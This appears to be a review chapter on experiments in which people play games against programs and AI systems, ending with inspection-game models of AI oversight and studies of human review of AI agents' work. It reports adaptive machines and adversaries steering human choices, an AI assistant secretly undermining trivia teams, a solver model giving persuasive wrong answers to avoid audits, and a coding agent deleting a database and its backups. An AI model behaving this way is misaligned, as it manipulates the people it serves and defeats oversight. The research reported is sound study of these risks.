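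The harder memory task made little difference to how well students mixed. Against the exploitative programs, they chose Down 54 per cent of the time with the six-digit number and 56 per cent with the one-digit number, compared with 33 per cent in equilibrium. Their choices were serially correlated in both cases. The harder task did seem to affect learning, since earnings rose over the rounds only when students had one digit to remember. With six digits they earned more in the early rounds, perhaps because they stuck to a simple plan while others experimented. Overall average earnings were almost identical (0.74 and 0.73).

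In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, March (2019) surveyed 90 experiments with computer players and found that subjects often learned to exploit the programs, even with little information about how they worked. But more sophisticated programs can beat people. In two experiments on double auctions, where buyers and sellers continually post and accept offers, trading programs earned more than people did.

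### Learning from rewards and learning about the opponent

Whether a person can exploit a program, or avoid being exploited by one, may depend on their role in the game. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a two-action game in which both players earn the same in equilibrium. The favoured player can win the largest prize, 100 points, with the action that equilibrium play uses two thirds of the time. The other player's chance at that prize comes from the action used one third of the time in equilibrium, so chasing it makes that player predictable.

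When 64 people played one another, those in the second role chose the tempting action 48 per cent of the time in the first hundred rounds and 45 per cent in the second hundred. Only 15 per cent of them earned more than their opponent.

Griessinger and colleagues fitted three learning rules to each person's choices: reinforcement learning, fictitious play, and the influence model, which extends fictitious play by accounting for how the opponent reacts to the player's choices. The influence model fitted most people best, while reinforcement learning fitted best for fewer than one in ten. In the disadvantaged role, players whose choices fitted the influence model better played closer to equilibrium and trailed their opponents by less, but did not earn more in total.

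Another 76 people played 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against the influence model. In the favoured role, they earned less and played further from equilibrium against the influence model. In the disadvantaged role, the choice of program made no difference. This fits the idea that the tempting prize kept their attention on their own rewards. However, the labels for how people learn come from comparing how well similar models fit, and Salmon's simulations showed that such comparisons can easily pick the wrong rule.

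### Pricing markets with one algorithm

In many markets, people and programs can both gain, so they aren't strictly opponents. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) studied markets in which three firms repeatedly choose a high or a low price. Each firm earns 800 if all three choose the high price and 480 if all three choose the low price. If only one firm chooses the low price, it earns 1,440 and the other two earn nothing. The 309 participants played three repeated games of at least 20 rounds each, with new rivals in each game.

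In half of the treatments, an algorithm set one firm's price using a three-player version of tit-for-tat. It began with the high price, then chose the high price with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had chosen it in the previous round. Some participants knew whether their market included an algorithm, while others knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance that it did. The table gives the share of high prices in rounds 6 to 19 of the third game.

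| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was an algorithm | 28% | 38% |
| That there was a 50 per cent chance of one | 22% | 51% |

Overall, prices were significantly higher when participants faced an algorithm. In separate tests of participants who knew whether they faced one and participants who didn't, the difference was significant only for those who didn't. Knowing had no significant effect on prices by itself.

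The firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals. When one rival had just chosen the high price and the other the low one, the algorithm chose the high price half the time, compared with 26 per cent for people, so it was more likely to be undercut. Each firm would do best if one of its rivals adopted the algorithm, so the gain to the industry doesn't give any single firm a reason to adopt it first.

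Participants who were unsure whether an algorithm was present also guessed, for money, how likely it was. Their average guess was 46 per cent when an algorithm was present and 58 per cent when it wasn't. They seem to have taken cooperation as a sign of a human opponent.

### Language models as players

Experimenters lose some of this control when they use a language model as the opponent, because the model does not follow a rule they wrote. They can still compare how people and language models play against the same fixed program. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) did this for rock-paper-scissors with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, using results for people from an earlier experiment.

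One program repeated its move after a win, and after a loss switched to the move that beats its last move. Against it, people won about 2 more rounds than they lost, and the language models won 4.5 more. The other program repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move that its last move beats. Against this one, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the language models lost 6.4 more than they won. The programs are equally simple, so the models' trouble with the second one suggests that they relied on a fixed habit rather than working out the opponent's rule.

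This is weak evidence about current models, since most of the somewhat newer ones that Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues tested found such patterns sooner than people did. People did not play against the models in either study. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Akata and co-authors paired language models with live human players in repeated games.

### Knowing that the opponent is a machine

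Shachat and Swarthout found that people mostly played the same way against programs as against other people. But the subjects thought throughout that they were playing a person, so the study did not test how people play against an opponent they know is a machine.

March's survey covers only experiments that did not deceive subjects about the computer players. In general, people behaved more selfishly towards computer players than towards other people, and came closer to what theory predicts for rational players. In public-good games, for example, they contributed about half as much when the other members of the group were programs.

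Experiments with programmed opponents often differ from those with human opponents in two other ways. Most experimenters told subjects exactly how the program would play, which removes doubt about the opponent. The program's earnings also usually go to nobody, so subjects have less reason to be generous. In a public-good experiment by Yamakawa and Okano, which March reviews, contributions rose when other participants received the program's earnings. Normann and Sternberg also paid the algorithm's profit to a participant, which may be one reason knowing about the algorithm made so little difference in their experiment.

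An experiment by Farjam and Kirchkamp, also in March's survey, isolates the effect of expecting programs. People traded an asset in two kinds of market, both without programs. In one kind they knew all the traders were human, and in the other they thought some might be programs. Price bubbles were smaller in the second kind, so the expectation alone changed how people traded.

People also seem more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a person. In nine experiments reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played social dilemmas with either a person or an artificial agent, and they cooperated less with the artificial agent. Karpus and colleagues found that mistrust did not explain the difference.

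In the experiment by Dürsch and colleagues, subjects knew that they faced a program. They sold 33 per cent more than the equilibrium quantity, or 17 per cent more in the paid laboratory sessions. In a separate experiment, human pairs sold 9 per cent less than the equilibrium quantity. The two experiments differed in length and market details, but the gap is large. People may hesitate to push a human rival into the follower's role because they consider it unfair or fear retaliation.

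Knowing that the opponent is a program seems to matter less in games with little room for fairness or cooperation. A 1987 auction experiment found no significant difference between bidding against people and bidding against programs, which fits what Levitt and colleagues saw when their poker players faced a computer.

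## Machines that adapt to the person and steer the outcome

Most of the programs that people learned to exploit followed a fixed rule. A program that changes its rule based on how a person reacts may instead steer that person. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested both possibilities in a single game. They kept the payoffs the same and varied only how the machine learned, and play moved towards four different outcomes.

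### A bar to keep small

Sixty people from an online platform took part, 20 in each of three experiments. Moving a cursor left or right set a number h between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen grew and shrank with the person's cost, and the instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The cost also depended on a second number, m, which a computer set and the person never saw. The person's cost was

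h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125,

and the machine's cost was

m²/2 + h² − hm.

The person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15 for any fixed m, and the machine's cost is lowest at m = h for any fixed h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium.

If the machine always matches the person immediately, then m = h and the person's cost is 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader. The table adds two other outcomes that the machine's learning can lead to, and the point the person would choose if they controlled both numbers.

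| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg outcome, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's response | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### Slow and fast machines

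In the first experiment, the machine updated its action 60 times a second, each time moving a fraction α of the way towards the person's current action. Each person played fourteen 40-second trials, two at each of seven values of α from 0 to 1. The experimenters sometimes reversed the cursor's direction so that people could not memorise a good position.

When α was 0, people's average action, judging by the reported test statistics, was about −0.18, which is not significantly different from the Nash equilibrium. When α was 1, it was about 0.19, which is not significantly different from the Stackelberg equilibrium. The person's cost is 44 per cent lower at the Stackelberg equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, while the machine's cost is the same at both.

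The machine's speed matters because people find a good position by moving a little and watching the bar. Suppose both players are at −0.2 and the person moves to −0.1. If the machine stays at −0.2, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so the person goes back. If the machine follows, the cost falls to 0.116, so the person keeps going. At α = 0.003, the machine closes about a sixth of the gap in the first second. At α = 0.3, it closes nearly nine tenths of the gap in a tenth of a second, so the person sees the effect of both moves almost at once.

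The result at α = 0 was easy to reach, because the experimenters had fixed the machine at its Nash action and the person only had to find the best response to a number that never changed. The result at α = 1 is more interesting. In the market experiment by Dürsch and colleagues, most people did not lead the program that best responded, but in the bar game people ended up near the leader's position without needing a plan or even needing to know that they had an opponent.

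### Machines that learn how the person responds

In the other two experiments, the machine set its action, m, to L times the person's action, h. L started at 1, so the machine began by matching the person. People played ten pairs of 20-second trials, and the machine used each pair to revise L.

In the second experiment, the machine added a small constant to its action in one trial of each pair and measured how far the person moved in response. In theory, when L = 1, the person moves 0.2 to the left for every 1 that the machine moves to the right. The machine's best rule given that response is L = 1.17. Once the machine adopts this rule, people respond more strongly, so it has to revise L again. The process settles at L = 1.35, where the machine's estimate of the person's response is correct and its rule is the best one given that estimate. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural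 variations equilibrium.

By the last pair of trials, L did not differ significantly from 1.35, although both players' actions still fell slightly short of the equilibrium. The change helped the person and hurt the machine, whose cost at this equilibrium is more than twice its starting cost. The machine had computed its best action as if the person's way of responding would stay the same. But a larger L gives the person a reason to move further right, because doing so pulls the machine closer to where the person wants it.

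The third experiment used a simpler method that worked better for the machine. The machine used a slightly different L in one trial of each pair, then changed L in whichever direction had lowered its own cost. This method takes account of everything the person does in response, without estimating the person's cost. In theory, L falls to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the person's best action becomes 0, which is where the machine's cost is lowest.

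After ten pairs, the average actions were about 0.04 for the person and 0.03 for the machine, and L was about 0.53. The actions and the machine's cost narrowly missed being significantly different from the machine's optimum (P = 0.06 and 0.07). Each t value in this experiment is about three times the effect size listed beside it, which suggests about ten observations rather than the stated twenty. Still, play had clearly moved most of the way to the machine's optimum. Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when they started the machine at L = 0, when they moved its optimum to other nearby points, and when they used cost functions of a different shape.

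The machine did better than in the Stackelberg outcome and the person did worse, with the person's cost rising from 0.080 to 0.096. That is still a third less than the person's cost in the Nash equilibrium, so whether the person has been harmed depends on which machine they would otherwise have faced.

### Why best responses do not prevent steering

If the machine stayed at 0 whatever happened, the person could lower their cost from 0.096 to 0.087 by moving to −0.13. Under the rule m = 5h/11, the same move also takes the machine to −0.06, which raises the person's cost to 0.103. The person's cost under this rule is 0.096 + 0.397h², so their best response is to stay at 0, which is also what the machine's learning rule selects for.

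The machine's rule determines which combinations of actions are available, and a person who best responds picks the best of them for themselves. An observer checking each trial would find no mistakes. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium because the leader, here the machine, commits to a rule for responding rather than to a single action.

A person could resist only by treating the series of trials as one long game. The machine's cost increases with the square of the person's distance from 0, so someone who moved away from 0 whenever L fell could train the machine to raise L again, though their own cost would be higher in the meantime. Chasnov and colleagues note that a machine could in turn learn to anticipate such tactics, and so on without end, but they saw no sign of this regress. Their design gave people little chance to start it, because sessions lasted 10 to 14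 minutes, the machine's actions were hidden, and everyone received $2 however large the bar was. The results show how people behave when they optimise within each trial, but are little evidence of how people behave when they have something to lose and know that a machine is adapting to them.

### Publication and follow-up experiments

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) published the study under the same title in *Scientific Reports*. Two follow-ups support parts of it, but they come from the same University of Washington laboratory and so are not independent replications.

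*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test of the machine's adaptation speed in games where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with 30 people per version. Play again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the Stackelberg outcome as the machine adapted faster. Play was near the Nash equilibrium even when the machine adapted slowly from a starting point other than its Nash action, which is better evidence of convergence than play against a machine fixed at that action. The machine's cost was lowest at an intermediate speed, so a designer could lower it just by choosing how fast the machine adapts.

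The same experimenters also showed some people a grid of shaded dots instead of a single circle for their current cost. The dots showed the cost of each nearby position if the machine stayed where it was. These people's play moved towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them. The dots were accurate at each moment but left out the machine's reaction, so people who followed them gave up some of the advantage of leading. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the dots more when the machine was slow, because its reactions were then harder to anticipate.

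A machine can use much the same technique to help the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), both players had the same cost, h²/2 + m²/2, but only the person could see it, so the machine had to find the best point by watching what the person did.

Suppose the machine's first guess for its own action, m, is 0.6, when the best value is 0. It holds m at 0.6 for one trial, and the person settles at h = 0. In the next trial, the machine follows the rule m = h + 0.6, which gives the person some control over m. The person's cost is now lowest at h = −0.3, which brings m down to 0.3, and the machine takes 0.3 as its new guess. In theory, the error halves with each pair of trials.

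Eighty people played this version, with eight different starting guesses for the machine, and another 60 played versions with more dimensions. The machine's guesses converged on the best point in every version, closely matching simulations. The experimenters excluded anyone who failed a practice task of finding a minimum five times, so the results apply to people who could do the task. The experimenters also chose the cost function. A real assistive device, such as a powered leg brace that adapts to its wearer, would have to work with a cost function that nobody has specified and that may change as the person tires.

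### Adversaries trained on models of human choice

In the bar games, researchers could predict people's responses with calculus because they had set the costs. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied tasks where no simple formula describes how people behave. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices, then trained a second program, the adversary, to push the network's choices towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on people.

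The experiments used three tasks. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward, and the adversary's target was to get them to choose a particular option. In the second, people had to respond to one signal and hold back at another, and the target was to increase their errors. In the third, an investor repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to a partner, who decided how much to return. One version of the adversary played the partner to earn as much as possible, while another played to make the two players' earnings equal. The adversaries shifted people's behaviour towards the target in all three tasks.

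The networks that modelled human choice had only 3 to 10 units, which fits Hirasawa and colleagues' finding that an opponent can profit from even slight predictability in O'Neill's card game. But the adversary also had more power than an opponent in an ordinary game. In the first task, for example, it controlled the rewards people learned from, so even sensible learning led them toward the adversary's target.

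### Detecting an adversary from people's choices

In *Attractor Inversion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to detect this kind of steering. They fitted networks with just four units to choices in a two-option reward task and a respond-or-hold-back task. They then looked for fixed points, the levels at which a modelled person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening.

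In the reward task, the fixed point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 without an adversary to +1.11 with one. If these figures are log odds, the chance of choosing the relevant option rose from about 44 to 75 per cent. In the other task, the fixed point for holding back also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32. George and colleagues conclude that the adversaries changed the overall pattern of people's decisions, not just individual choices.

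They also report that 36 per cent of people resisted, and that a person's fixed point beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The units suggest that susceptibility was measured as the change from the starting level. If so, some of the correlation could be an artefact, because anyone whose starting level is underestimated by chance will appear to shift further upwards.

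The proposed audit would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. The drift could have innocent causes, such as a change in taste. If the normal range covered 99 per cent of ordinary users, an audit of a million people whom nobody was steering would flag 10,000 of them. The method may therefore be more useful for comparing groups of users than for deciding whether a system has steered a particular person.

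### From sliders to richer tasks

Game theory may predict behaviour unusually well in smooth movement tasks. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks in which two people competed for control while trying to save effort. Pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria, but individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a machine estimated how much each of ten people cared about accuracy in a tracking task and adjusted its help accordingly. Its estimates levelled off within about 15 seconds of a person becoming active, and the person and machine settled into a stable pattern.

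In tasks like these, people get continuous feedback, and small changes in action have small effects on cost. The bar game also had a single best position for each rule the machine used, so people who kept adjusting were unlikely to get stuck in the wrong place. O'Neill's card game and minimum-effort games have few of these advantages, and people in them often stay away from the predicted or preferred equilibrium for a whole session. There is little reason to expect a machine to steer people as precisely in those games as it did with a slider.

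Machines can also steer people in tasks that are not smooth, as the experiments with trained adversaries show. *Learning to Lie*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the evidence to conversation and teamwork. Teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant decided how to influence the group using a model of how the members' trust in it changed over time. It harmed the team's performance with both models the researchers tried, one based on earlier literature and one learned from data.

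## Inspection experiments and human oversight of AI

People who oversee AI systems must repeatedly decide whether a piece of work is worth checking. Game theorists model this decision with the inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to comply with a rule and the other chooses whether to pay for a check. Economists have applied the game to tax authorities, regulators and employers, and some AI researchers now use similar games to study oversight.

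### Why a higher fine should not reduce violations

In the simplest version, a violation earns the violator g, but the violator pays a fine p if the inspector checks. A check costs the inspector k and earns a reward r if it finds a violation. The fine is larger than the gain, and the reward is larger than the cost of a check. The table lists the potential violator's payoff first.

| | Inspector: Check | Inspector: Don't check |
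|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Comply** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

As in matching pennies, one player wants the choices to match and the other doesn't, so both must mix in equilibrium. If the other player violates with probability v, checking earns the inspector vr − k on average and not checking earns nothing, so the inspector is indifferent when v = k/r. If the inspector checks with probability c, violating earns the other player g − cp on average and complying earns nothing, so that player is indifferent when c = g/p.

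The fine appears only in the formula for how often inspectors check, so raising it should reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. If a higher fine did deter people, inspectors would find fewer violations and check less, until violating was as attractive as before.

### Fines in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction with 196 people in Leipzig. Subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. They kept their roles for 30 rounds, but the computer regrouped them at random each round. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. A check cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief. The fine was 6 points for half of the rounds and 25 for the other half, and half of the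 sessions started with the higher fine.

In equilibrium, people steal 50 per cent of the time under either fine, while inspectors check 83 per cent of the time under the low fine and 20 per cent under the high one. The table compares these equilibrium rates with the observed rates, shown as interquartile ranges across rounds.

| | Thefts, fine of 6 | Thefts, fine of 25 | Checks, fine of 6 | Checks, fine of 25 |
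|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Observed, low fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Observed, high fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |
| Logit QRE, λ = 0.2 (illustration) | 59% | 28% | 54% | 39% |

Inspectors checked less when the fine was high, but the drop was much smaller than Nash equilibrium predicts. Theft also fell, though the equilibrium predicts no change. Both effects were statistically significant, but there were only ten sessions, and the test accounts for repeated choices by the same person but not for subjects' influence on one another.

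The thieves' behaviour made sense given how the inspectors behaved. Under the low fine, a theft earns about 1.9 points on average if inspectors check 52 per cent of the time. Under the high fine, it loses 4 points on average if they check 36 per cent of the time. The inspectors had much less reason to adjust, because a check earned 1 point on average when the theft rate was 60 per cent and lost 1 point when it was 40 per cent. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. That is right about thieves and inspectors taken together, but even a perfectly rational thief would steal less under the higher fine if inspectors adjusted too little.

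Quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose noisily and expect noise from others, produces the same pattern. The last row of the table solves

v = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(5 − pc))]

c = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(10v − 5))]

with λ = 0.2, a value chosen for illustration and not estimated from the data. It gets every direction right but overstates how much the high fine deters. Halving λ raises the predicted theft rate under the high fine from 28 to 34 per cent, but checks then hardly respond to the fine, falling only from 51 to 46 per cent. Rauhut and Junker reached a similar account with simulated players whose decisions were about half random.

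The order of the fines also mattered. Under each fine, inspection was closer to equilibrium when that fine came second, but theft was further from it. Fifteen rounds may be too few to reach equilibrium. Rauhut (2009) found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in this kind of game.

The theory also predicts that the inspector's reward should affect only violations. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people and found that stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft but also increased inspection. So both roles show the own-payoff effect seen in matching pennies.

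### Sanctions and rewards in lasting relationships

Inspectors often deal with the same people for years. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) kept pairs of subjects together for at least 70 rounds as employer and employee. The employee earned 20 points for working, 35 for shirking unchecked and 15 for shirking when checked. When the employee worked, the employer earned 45 without checking and 30 with a check. When the employee shirked, the employer earned 5 without checking and 10 with a check. In the equilibrium of a single round, the employer checks 75 per cent of the time and the employee shirks 75 per cent of the time.

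Employers checked 70 per cent of the time overall and 75 per cent in the last third of the session, but employees shirked only 46 per cent of the time, with little change over the rounds. Employers' frequencies thus converged to equilibrium, while employees' did not. At these rates, an employee earned almost the same from working and shirking, while an employer would have earned about 27 points by not checking and 21 by checking. Employers therefore seem to have checked far too often, but with a fixed partner, a check may make up for the lost points by discouraging later shirking.

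Other pairs played the same game, except that after seeing what the employee had done, the employer could spend up to 5 points to lower or raise the employee's earnings by three times that amount.

| Employer's extra option | Checks | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% |
| Sanctions, only after a check | 56% | 29% |
| Sanctions at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Rewards, only after a check | 76% | 29% |
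| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% |

Rewards and sanctions both reduced shirking, although a selfish employer would never pay for either in a single round, so neither should have had any effect. Rewards worked best when employers could give them without a check. Of the employees who had received the maximum reward without a check, 2 per cent shirked in the next round, compared with 32 per cent of those who had worked unchecked and received nothing. Some of this difference may arise because employers were more generous in relationships that were already going well. Sanctions seem to have worked mainly as a threat, since employees who had been caught and received the maximum sanction shirked again about half the time, much like those who had escaped punishment.

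In every round, these employers learned what the employee had done, whether or not they had checked. An employer needs that knowledge to reward good work without checking it, and people overseeing AI usually lack it.

*Encouraging compliance* (2012), an earlier working paper from the same group, compared fines for people caught violating with bonuses for people found complying. In theory, fines would reduce violations and bonuses would increase them. This differs from the result above, presumably because the authority in this paper keeps the fines and pays the bonuses, so fines make checking more profitable and bonuses make it less profitable. Fines did deter violations in the experiment, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

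### AI oversight as a game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to AI training. A solver model answers questions and may give a persuasive but wrong answer, while an auditor model decides whether to check. If false alarms carry no penalty, the equilibrium share of bad answers is the cost of an audit divided by the reward for catching a bad answer. The audit rate is the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the gap between its reward for a good answer and its punishment for a bad one. Harsher punishment therefore lowers the audit rate, as a higher fine does in the inspection game.

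Agarwal and colleagues add that the mixed equilibrium is generally not a stable attractor, so models that gradually adjust their behaviour need not settle there. Frequent audits make bad answers rarer, which makes audits less worthwhile. Once audits become rare, models again gain from giving bad answers. They therefore had a program keep changing the rewards during training to hold the models near a point that is not an equilibrium, where answers are good and audits are rare.

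They tried this on programming problems with a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Wrong solutions fell from 62 to 29 per cent of all responses, but stayed at about 60 per cent with fixed rewards. On a different set of problems, wrong solutions made up 57 per cent of responses, compared with 84 per cent under a simple fixed reward. But the model also declined to answer more often and solved fewer of these problems overall. Each method had only one training run. The instability may matter less for people, since shirking in Nosenzo's experiment was fairly steady, although an average over pairs can hide cycles within each pair.

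*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a human and an AI agent with little conflict between them. The agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human is no worse off. The proof assumes that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked and that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever that player changes strategy. In the version they tested, the two players have identical payoffs, so the guarantee follows almost immediately, but it is difficult to give a real AI system such payoffs.

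Even with identical payoffs, the players have to coordinate. In one of the tests, an unsafe action lowers both players' payoffs by 50, and asking and overseeing lower them by 0.1 each. Asking and overseeing are each a waste without the other, so doing neither can also be an equilibrium, much like low effort in a minimum-effort game. When an action is certain to be unsafe, asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.2 per cent chance that the human will oversee. If only one action in 250 is unsafe and the agent can't tell which, that chance must exceed 50 per cent. If fewer than one in 500 are unsafe, asking is never worthwhile.

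In a test on simulated office and household tasks, the agent learned to ask 99 per cent of the time at risky steps and 4 per cent at safe ones. However, a language model also played the human overseer, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. The human knows how much each outcome matters, and the agent knows how good its proposed action is. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of damage. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator lets the robot proceed. The operator would step in only if the chance of damage exceeded 34 per cent.

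Suppose the robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged. Asking costs 100, and an operator who relies only on the original 30 per cent estimate would approve the grab anyway, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected damage, the robot asks and the operator stops the grab. Tong shows that repetition can lead to this understanding, either because the operator sees how earlier actions turned out or because the robot's requests become credible signals. Learning from outcomes may require the stack to fall a few times. The result is a theorem about ideal players, and the experiments on stated beliefs give reason to doubt that people would revise their expectations as ideal players do.

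### Playing against an adaptive inspector

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had 67 people play 150 rounds of an inspection game against an algorithm. The participants played the employee and thought the employer was another person. The algorithm used a rule fitted to earlier human players. The rule tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how the algorithm's own choices affected the employee's expectations.

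People worked 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in equilibrium. Of the learning rules that Sohail and colleagues fitted, the one that described people best was influence play, in which players consider how their own actions change the opponent's beliefs. It outperformed a model without learning by only a little more than twice the standard error, so this is modest evidence about how people reasoned. People with a higher estimated weight on their influence over the employer did earn more.

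GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, worked 34.3 per cent of the time and earned about as much as people did. Influence play also fitted GPT-5's choices best, even though GPT-5 was not prompted to predict its opponent. In a separate rock-paper-scissors task, it earned more than people against every type of opponent, and its earnings rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's earnings fell. The models saw a written record of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them, so the comparison was not entirely equal. Still, a language model in the inspected role can evidently respond to an inspector about as well as a person can. The study did not test a person inspecting an AI system, which is closer to oversight.

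### People checking the work of AI agents

The experiment closest to that situation is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a defect that the check missed in two. The instructions warned that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

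Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it.

Participants resolved hidden defects in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people careful only briefly, but the second figure comes from just six people, and success on hidden defects did not differ overall before and after a visible failure. The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Every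 participant saw these results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

Outside the laboratory, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Between the earliest and latest tenths of the pooled reviews, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human authors' code fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

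Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers commented less. But the agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and better code needs fewer comments. An inspector who faces fewer violations should check less, so the records cannot show whether these reviewers were careless or were right to check less. Finding out would require an independent measure of how many defects they let through.

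Reports of failures show what can happen when approval becomes routine, but not how often it happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. An agent can also act too fast for a person to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

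People may also miss errors that other checks catch. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three X-ray experiments run jointly by a person and a team of AI agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors introduced by one group of agents. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could judge whether the results made physical sense.

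### From experimental subjects to overseers

The effect of an inspector's own incentives is probably the safest laboratory finding to apply to AI oversight. In equilibrium, making checks cheaper or better rewarded reduces violations, and the experiments suggest that it also leads people to check more. Raising the penalty on the AI system is less certain to help, because its effect depends on how much less overseers check in response. Experimental subjects differ from AI overseers in several ways, so even these inferences are uncertain.

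Violations were common in the experiments. Even when employers could give rewards at any time, employees shirked in 15 per cent of rounds. But if catching one serious violation is worth the cost of 1,000 checks, checking breaks even when only one piece of work in 1,000 contains a violation. At that rate, an overseer who made 1,000 checks would have a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing. Experience is therefore a poor guide to whether checking is worthwhile when violations are this rare, even if people learn quickly when violations are frequent.

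Overseers also get less feedback. Inspectors in Leipzig, like the employers in Nosenzo's experiment, learned what the other player had done even when they had not checked. An overseer who skips a check may learn of a mistake months later or never. Skipping then seems harmless to someone who learns by reinforcement, while most checks take time and find nothing. Planting known errors in the work would provide some of the missing feedback if overseers saw the results.

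Professional duty could push in the other direction. Subjects could stop checking whenever they expected to gain nothing from it, whereas a reviewer's job, reputation or legal obligations may require checking. An inspector who is bound to check at a set rate can do better than in equilibrium. With Rauhut and Junker's fine of 25, if the inspector checks a random 21 per cent of the time, a thief loses a quarter of a point per theft on average, so someone who cared only about points would never steal. An inspector who decides afresh each round can't sustain this, because every check is wasted when nobody steals. Duty may not maintain the quality of checks, however. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust.

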